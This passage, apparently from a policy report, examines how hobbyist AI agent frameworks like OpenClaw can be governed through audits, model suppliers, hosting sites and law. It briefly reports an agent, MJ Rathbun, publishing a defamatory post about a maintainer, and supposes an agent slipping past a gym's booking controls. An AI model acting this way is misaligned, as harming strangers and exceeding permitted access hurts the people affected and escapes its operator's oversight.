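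The most thorough outside check came from Trail of Bits, a security company that worked with OpenAI on a programme to find flaws in important open-source software. AI models look for the flaws, and engineers check the results before maintainers see them. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme produced 64 pull requests and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in its first week.

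At OpenClaw, the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. None was critical. These figures come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own account from September. Several problems had the same few causes:

- Permissions got lost when one agent passed a request to another.
- The program had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule attached to one name could miss another.
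- The program checked one resource and then acted on a different one.
- A long-running job could keep access that the operator had already withdrawn.

The maintainers fixed everything in the audit that needed fixing, both in version 2.0 and in an update to the older release. Professionals would have done the same, and few weekend projects ever get such an audit. This one wasn't entirely independent, since OpenAI organised it, donates to the foundation and employs Steinberger, but the flaws were still found and fixed.

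The repairs reach only operators who update. Early versions of the database program MongoDB, for example, accepted connections from anywhere without a password. The developers changed this default in their main Linux packages in 2014, but many owners never changed their old settings, and in January 2017 attackers wiped tens of thousands of exposed databases and demanded ransoms.

### From hobby to company

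Toran Bruce Richards, who created AutoGPT as a hobby project, became a professional agent builder when his company, Significant Gravitas, raised $12 million in October 2023 in a round led by the venture capital firm Redpoint. The company later put its new AutoGPT platform under a licence that forbids using it to build a competing product, but left the original program under the MIT licence. The platform's licence protects the company's market and does nothing for strangers whom an agent might harm.

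Steinberger took a job instead. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on OpenClaw's server, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was among those who approached him. According to Fortune, he chose OpenAI to get the "latest toys", and said that he wanted to have fun and make an impact. Critics accused him of selling out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called him a genius and wrote that he expected personal agents to quickly become a core part of the company's products. Steinberger's announcement was a little more cautious, saying that he wanted to build an agent his mother could use and that this would take a lot more thought about safety.

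Professional standards of software security reached OpenClaw. By the end of April, each release followed a script and needed sign-off, and automated tests ran on every pull request. Engineers from NVIDIA and Tencent helped with security, and OpenAI supplied a tool that searches for flaws. A laboratory had hired OpenClaw's author, but that doesn't fully explain these changes, because the project was already receiving more than a dozen security reports a day and companies were starting to depend on it. Professional caution about autonomy is less evident, since OpenClaw still runs commands without asking, seven months after the hiring.

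OpenClaw influenced large companies in turn. At its Build conference in 2026, Microsoft announced Scout, a family of always-on agents that run on OpenClaw's code, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "enterprise grade Claws". Microsoft's version has more controls, and each Scout agent has its own identity, which might make it easier to trace than MJ Rathbun was. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said that every company needs an OpenClaw strategy.

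Companies seem to have learned from OpenClaw how many people would accept an agent that works around the clock without asking first, and to have taken some of its code. This is an inference, as none of the companies has described its plans in quite those terms. Saying that hobbyists gave the companies their interest in autonomy would probably go too far, because OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025, ten months before OpenClaw existed. But Operator asked for confirmation before significant steps such as placing an order or sending an email.

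TechSpot suggests that most people have already switched to agents that do 80% of the same work inside an app they pay for. If so, company staff now choose the defaults that affect most of the public, and their employers can discipline them for choosing badly. The people who still run home-built agents would increasingly be those who care most about control, and they are also the most likely to change the settings.

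### Where the maintainers' influence stops

MJ Rathbun's personality file lacked the template's cautions about acting in public, and any operator can delete those cautions in a minute. A maintainer could make removing them slightly slower by putting them into code, but somebody would soon publish a fork or instructions for taking them out. Operators can also easily switch to a rival framework such as Hermes Agent.

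Competition can favour more restrictions. OpenClaw's maintainers compare their program with Hermes on how well each can separate an agent's work from the rest of the system, and companies pay for stronger security. But customers want protection for themselves. A framework that made agents treat strangers more considerately would be slower and more annoying for the person choosing it, so a maintainer who made this change alone would probably lose some users. If the maintainers of the two or three most popular frameworks adopted the same default together, operators would have less reason to switch.

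Security work doesn't substitute for this. Nobody broke into MJ Rathbun, and by its operator's account the agent wrote the post attacking Shambaugh while following its general instructions. The post would still have gone out if all 24 of the audit's repairs had been in place.

The maintainers have accepted drawbacks for other people's sake before. Steinberger writes that some of the restrictions added in early 2026 took features away from ordinary users to guard against threats most of them would never face, because companies were by then running OpenClaw in production. Those companies could send engineers, donate money or stop using the program. But a volunteer defamed by somebody else's agent can file a complaint on GitHub, which the maintainers can close as expected behaviour.

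## Model suppliers, hosting sites and the law

People harmed by a badly run agent have little influence over the developers of its framework, but others can act against its operator. The agent's model usually runs on the servers of a company that can refuse service, and the agent acts through websites whose owners can close its accounts. Courts where the operator lives can also punish them. These measures can reach even operators who don't care what other builders think.

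### Access by account

To use a commercial model, an operator opens an account, accepts the supplier's usage policy and gets an API key. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which programs use a service. The agent framework attaches the key, a secret string, to every request, so the supplier can identify which account to bill or cut off. If the supplier closes the account, the agent stops at its next call to the model.

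The largest suppliers' policies already forbid much of what home-built agents have done wrong, including harassment and breaking into other people's systems. A policy can work even if the operator doesn't believe in it, but the supplier has to notice the breach, and it sees only the text that reaches its servers. A request for a harsh blog post about a named software maintainer could come from a journalist or from an agent like MJ Rathbun, and an operator who rotates between suppliers shows each one only part of the job.

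A banned operator can usually open another account with a new email address and a different payment card. Some buy access through a reseller, which sends many customers' requests to the model under its own account. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify with a government ID before using some of its advanced models through the API. This makes a ban harder to evade, but careful hobbyists who want to use those models must also provide ID.

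### The subscription dispute

The clearest case so far of a supplier using its power over amateurs concerned pricing rather than their conduct. Anthropic sells subscriptions to its Claude models at flat monthly rates, which in early 2026 ran from $20 to $200. It designed them for people typing into a chat window, but many operators had connected OpenClaw to theirs. Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, announced that from the next day subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw, with similar tools to follow. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that operators could still use Claude with these tools if they paid for each token.

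Anthropic gave cost and capacity as its reasons, not safety. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes an email in which Anthropic told customers that the tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Part of the strain came from processing the same text repeatedly. Most of an agent's context stays the same from one pass through its loop to the next, and a supplier can save work by storing that part in processed form, which engineers call prompt caching. Anthropic built its own tools to make the most of caching, but OpenClaw and its rivals often didn't, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026).

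The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates that a single agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude at API prices, which must describe extreme cases. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* gives a first-hand figure from an admittedly demanding user, whose metered bill came to between $25 and $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, or roughly four to seven times the price of the most expensive subscription. More than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were estimated to be running at the time, so the capacity argument is believable.

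Steinberger did not accept it, and accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then deciding to "lock out open source". He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to negotiate, but by their account got only a week's delay. The timing looked bad because Steinberger had joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, less than two months earlier. Anthropic's own Claude Code also stayed inside the subscription. But Anthropic intended the rule for every outside framework, and few companies would keep selling a service at a quarter of its list price to customers who use it around the clock. Rivalry and cost may both have played a part.

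In May, Anthropic announced a partial return. Subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents, of $20 on the cheapest paid plan and $100 or $200 on the larger ones. Use would be charged against the credit at API prices, and any unused credit would expire at the end of the month. Since heavy users had been getting hundreds of dollars' worth of use from a $20 plan, many saw this as a cut. Theo Browne, a developer and popular YouTuber, estimated that people using Claude through certain outside tools would get 25 times less use than before. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* noted that OpenAI was meanwhile offering new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent.

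Anthropic paused the planned credits on 15 June, the day they were due to start, and never introduced them in that form. Use by third-party apps went on counting against ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. What an operator paid still depended on how the tool connected. In July, a developer who logged in to Claude directly from Pi, a rival coding agent, got a warning that the use would cost extra, per token, according to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans, on top of the subscription limits. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 a month for an individual on a Max plan.

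By late November, OpenClaw operators could use Claude in two ways. They could pay by the token with an API key, or have OpenClaw work through a copy of Claude Code already logged in on the same machine, which counted against the subscription's limits. Operators who take the second route are in roughly the same position as in March, but nothing guarantees that this will last. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* says that subscription logins are for ordinary use of Anthropic's own applications, that outside developers may not route requests through customers' plans, and that the company can enforce these restrictions without notice. OpenClaw's *Anthropic* warns users that Anthropic can change the billing at any time.

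In April, Anthropic changed the terms for a large number of amateurs overnight, which no maintainer or professional body could have done. But the change applied equally to careful and careless operators. It also pushed customers towards competitors, and OpenClaw's documentation lists subscription-style plans from OpenAI and three Chinese companies as alternatives. Every supplier has to pay for the electricity and hardware used by agents that run all night, so rivals will probably have to end flat rates too. They have no such shared reason to require operators to read their agents' posts before publication, and a supplier that did so alone would probably lose customers, just as a maintainer would lose users.

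Metering does affect conduct in one way, by making unattended running expensive. An operator who pays by the token may run heartbeats less often or, less helpfully, switch them to a cheaper model that is easier to trick.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

An operator can avoid suppliers altogether by using an open-weight model, though it will be somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* put the lag at 6 to 12 months, and later estimates are lower. Hugging Face's report for autumn 2026 puts it at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026.

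Such estimates depend on what researchers measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task a model can complete. The best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can, and the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, growing by a factor of 1.74 takes 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open models lag by counting the days since a closed model first matched the best open model's score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December, because it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models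 they kept private.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. In the Hugging Face figures, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, each solved 69% of the tasks in a software engineering test, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. In a test of scientific work, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13% against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and most of the other open models scored below 10%. An open model is therefore nearly as good as a closed one for an amateur who wants an agent to write code, but much worse for one who wants help with laboratory science.

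The lag between open-weight and closed models hardly matters for most of the harm that home-built agents have done. MJ Rathbun wrote its attack in February 2026, and open-weight models have since passed everything that was on sale then. If a supplier blocks such posts, the operator will just switch to a model that writes them. The lag matters more for dangerous abilities that appear first in closed models, because defenders then have a few months to prepare.

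### Running one at home

The leading open models are too big for an ordinary home computer. A model's parameters have to fit in memory, preferably on a graphics card. Compressed to 4 bits each, a billion parameters take up half a gigabyte. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion, so its parameters alone need about 550 gigabytes, the combined memory of 23 high-end consumer cards with 24 gigabytes each. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's summer report, the largest Chinese open model released in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Models with more than 100 billion parameters accounted for 1% of downloads where the size was known.

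Qwen3.8-27B is a more realistic choice. Alibaba released it in August, and it gained likes on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model. Its 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which leaves about 10 gigabytes of a 24-gigabyte card for the context.

Suppose a computer with such a card costs $2,500 and lasts three years, or $69 a month. If it runs around the clock and draws 70 watts on average, it uses about 50 kilowatt-hours a month, which adds $9 at 18 cents each. The agent then costs $78 a month no matter how much it does. For comparison, the table gives the cost of 48 heartbeats a day for 30 days at Anthropic's input prices, with no discount for reused text. OpenClaw estimates that each heartbeat uses 100,000 tokens with the full history and up to 5,000 when it starts fresh.

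| Model | Heartbeats with full history | Heartbeats that start fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million tokens | $576 | $29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, $0.10 per million tokens | $14 | $0.72 |
| Qwen3.8-27B at home | $78 | $78 |

The hardware price, lifetime and power use are round-number assumptions, and somebody who already owns a gaming computer pays only for the electricity. Output tokens would add only a little to the bill for Claude, because a heartbeat with nothing to report returns just a short code. Running a model at home is much cheaper than using a strong commercial model that rereads everything, but much more expensive than using a small commercial one. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to leave the suppliers. Privacy, independence and wanting to hide something are stronger reasons.

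Operators who want the strongest open models usually rent them cheaply from companies that run them on large servers. GLM-5.2 lists at $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. These companies can close accounts, just as Anthropic can, but several may offer the same model, so a refusal only delays the operator.

Governments could try to stop the release of open weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

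### Taking material down

Even an operator who runs a model at home usually relies on websites to get software and to publish what the agent makes. GitHub, Hugging Face and the registries where people share add-ons can remove a file, put it behind a login or close the uploader's account. American law generally doesn't hold these sites liable for what their users post, except in areas such as copyright, so the sites make most of these decisions under their own rules.

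In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's working demonstration of an attack that criminals were then using against Microsoft email servers. Security researchers protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. In response, GitHub rewrote its policy on dangerous software that June. The new policy generally allows code with both good and bad uses, while reserving the right to restrict material that is supporting an attack in progress.

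ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, started with very little checking. In February 2026 the security firm Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found 341 that were malicious, most of them from a single campaign. OpenClaw's developers responded by hiding any skill that several users had reported, refusing uploads from brand-new GitHub accounts and scanning skills for known malware. Amateurs run this control point themselves, and it protects operators who install strangers' skills, but it doesn't stop an operator from writing a harmful skill and keeping it on their own machine.

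Taking software down from its main site rarely removes every copy. At the end of November 2026, the Chinese company ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI, an open-source agent for testing computer defences, because attackers were using it to automate break-ins. The tool already had more than 1,300 forks on GitHub, and independent ones stayed online, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news digest. ThreatBook now plans to sell the tool only to companies whose identity it has checked. People who have the free version can keep it, but it will no longer get updates from ThreatBook and will be harder for new users to find.

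Hosting sites also depend on other companies. In May 2025, Civitai, a popular site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from the companies that process its card payments. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

### GPT-4chan

The best-known case of professionals using a hosting site against an independent developer dates from June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism. He connected the model to bots that posted on the same board without disclosing that they were machines. They posted about 15,000 messages in one day and more than 30,000 in total.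 Afterwards he published a video about the project and uploaded the model, called GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face.

Researchers objected within days. Some pointed out that no university ethics board would have approved an experiment on unsuspecting forum users, who could have included teenagers. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote a public statement condemning the deployment, and more than 300 people signed it. The signers conceded that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but saw no such reason for releasing the bots on the forum. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown any actual harm, and that the board was already full of such messages.

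Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies circulated elsewhere. Hugging Face could do nothing about the 30,000 posts, because the bots did not depend on its site.

In this case a professional norm did reach someone working outside any institution. Kilcher used his own name, had trained as a researcher and wanted other researchers to use his model, so their disapproval and the loss of the download page both affected him. The penalty was mild, since he kept his audience and within a year was helping to lead Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build a free chatbot. The statement came too late to change what he did, though it may have deterred others. If an anonymous operator had run the same bots from a home computer and uploaded nothing, the signatories could not have named anyone, and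 there would have been no page to take down.

### What European law exempts

European lawmakers have written several recent laws that touch on software of this kind, and they have mostly tried to leave hobbyists alone.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with three exceptions. A system loses the exemption if somebody puts it to a use that the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, or to one that it prohibits, such as manipulating people into harming themselves. The third exception covers transparency duties. The provider of a system that talks to people must design it so that they know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. An OpenClaw agent that emails strangers is such a system, so its open licence doesn't exempt whoever counts as its provider from this duty.

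The Act calls the person running a system a deployer, but the definition excludes anyone who uses AI for a "personal non-professional activity". A hobbyist whose agent sorts the family's email therefore has no duties as a deployer. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a hobbyist whose agent publishes articles about strangers. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question about data protection law, which exempts purely personal activities. In 2003 it held that the exemption did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her fellow parishioners on a web page, because an unlimited number of people could read it. By that reasoning, an operator in Europe whose agent posts personal details about a stranger online may already be breaking data protection law, whatever the AI Act requires.

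Two further laws deal with faulty and insecure software. The new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so a person injured by a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to build products securely and fix flaws, and most of its duties start in December 2027. Both laws exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

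| | Hobbyist who publishes code for free | Foundation that supports the code | Company that sells a product containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Exempt | Exempt if its activity is not commercial | Liable for defects, including those in the free code |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exempt | Light duties as a "steward", with no fines | Full duties |

The steward category fits the OpenClaw Foundation fairly well, since the foundation gives lasting support to software that businesses use. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. The arrangement puts the burden on whoever makes money from the code. This is sensible because a volunteer threatened with liability for every company's use of their work would probably stop publishing it.

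Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the Product Liability Directive would have helped the people agents have harmed so far. The Act covers security flaws, and MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh did not involve one. The Directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a damaged reputation.

### What an operator answers for

No country recognises an AI agent as a legal person, so courts look for the human or company responsible for it. An early test came in a Canadian small-claims case in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounts. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it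 caused the harm autonomously.

That leaves the question of whether the operator did anything wrong. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In the United States, a private person who sues for defamation generally has to prove at least negligence too. An operator who told an agent to blog often, gave it a combative personality and never read its posts would have some trouble arguing that they took reasonable care.

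Criminal law is less useful against carelessness. The main American law against computer break-ins punishes people who intentionally access a system without permission. If an agent gets past a gym's booking controls because its operator vaguely asked it to find a place in a class, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the operator intended to break in.

Professional norms can still matter in negligence law, because courts look at what careful people normally do. If most operators read what their agents write about named people, a victim's lawyer can cite that practice against one who didn't. But operators who skip a precaution can't rely on the defence that everyone else skips it too. In 1928 two barges sank in a storm off New Jersey, and the tugs pulling them had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but an American appeals court found the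 tugs' owners at fault in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a new device.

The practical obstacles are greater than the legal ones, starting with finding the operator. Anyone defamed by an anonymous account can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the host or model supplier to hand over its records, but American courts often require some evidence for the claim before unmasking a speaker. The records may lead to a throwaway email address or to another country. Even if the victim identifies the operator, the operator may be a student with no money. Suing costs far more than most such victims could recover, so the law, like reputation, mainly deters operators who are easy to identify and have something to lose.

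A duty to compensate also does little about the worst harms. For example, nobody who released a program that spread by itself through hospitals' computers could pay for the damage.

### China's restrictions

China's government acted against OpenClaw itself, through employers. In March 2026, according to press reports, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install the program on office computers. National cybersecurity authorities had already warned that a badly configured copy could expose its owner's data. Staff at some organisations had to report copies they had already installed.

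These were workplace rules, and they did not forbid anyone to run an agent at home. The state was not hostile to the software in general, and around the same time a district of Shenzhen was offering subsidies to businesses that built on OpenClaw. The restrictions reached bank employees because their managers could check their computers and discipline them. A Chinese hobbyist using Qwen or Kimi on a personal machine was in much the same position as a hobbyist in the United States.

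### Rules for the people downstream

The most prominent national measure in the United States, the White House accord of September 2026, is narrower still. It consists of voluntary commitments by companies, and no hobbyist is a party to it.

Lawyers call people who adapt somebody else's model, including amateurs, downstream developers. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung argue that rules for the original makers may fail if anyone can later strip out a model's safety training or add dangerous abilities. They also consider regulating downstream developers directly, but note that these developers are numerous, varied and increasing quickly, which makes direct rules hard to enforce and likely to stifle harmless work. They expect regulators will mainly have to require the original makers to reduce the risk of modification, and would apply direct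 rules only to downstream developers who can still raise a risk to an unacceptable level.

Lawmakers who have tried to define when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it have set the threshold far above what hobbyists do. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a maker's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts the threshold for that model at about 1.9 × 10²⁴. A good home graphics card performs around 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would take about 600 years to reach that threshold. In California, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made people who adapted the largest models responsible only if they spent more than $10 million on the adaptation. Governor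 Gavin Newsom vetoed it after opponents argued, among other things, that makers who feared liability for other people's versions would stop releasing open models.

Thresholds like these are reasonable for dangerous abilities, which tend to need a lot of computing. They miss agents because most agent builders never modify a model. MJ Rathbun's operator changed a page of English, and nobody could tell that page from a harmless one by measuring computing power.

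Rules aimed at agents would have to apply to the act of running one. A government could require operators to register any agent that acts in public, as it licenses radio amateurs, and to give the agent an identifier traceable to them. Or it could make operators strictly liable, so that victims need not prove carelessness, as some legal systems do for the keepers of dangerous animals. Registration would help with honest operators who are careless. It would be very hard to enforce against others, since an agent on a home computer looks like any other internet user from the outside, and inspectors would have to find hundreds of thousands of machines. It would also burden people whose agents only sort invoices, and it would give a government a list of people who run software it may not like.

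The United States has tried to control hobbyist software before. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist, released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. The program soon spread abroad, but American law treated strong encryption as a weapon that required an export licence. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters had printed the program's source code as a book, which was legal to export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer.

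Strict liability avoids some of these problems because it requires no list and costs nothing to operators whose agents do no harm. But it still depends on finding the operator. Websites and model suppliers are easier for regulators to find, so a workable version would probably have to require them to keep some record of who is behind an agent's account. Such a check might be as easy to evade as the one DNA suppliers run on their customers.
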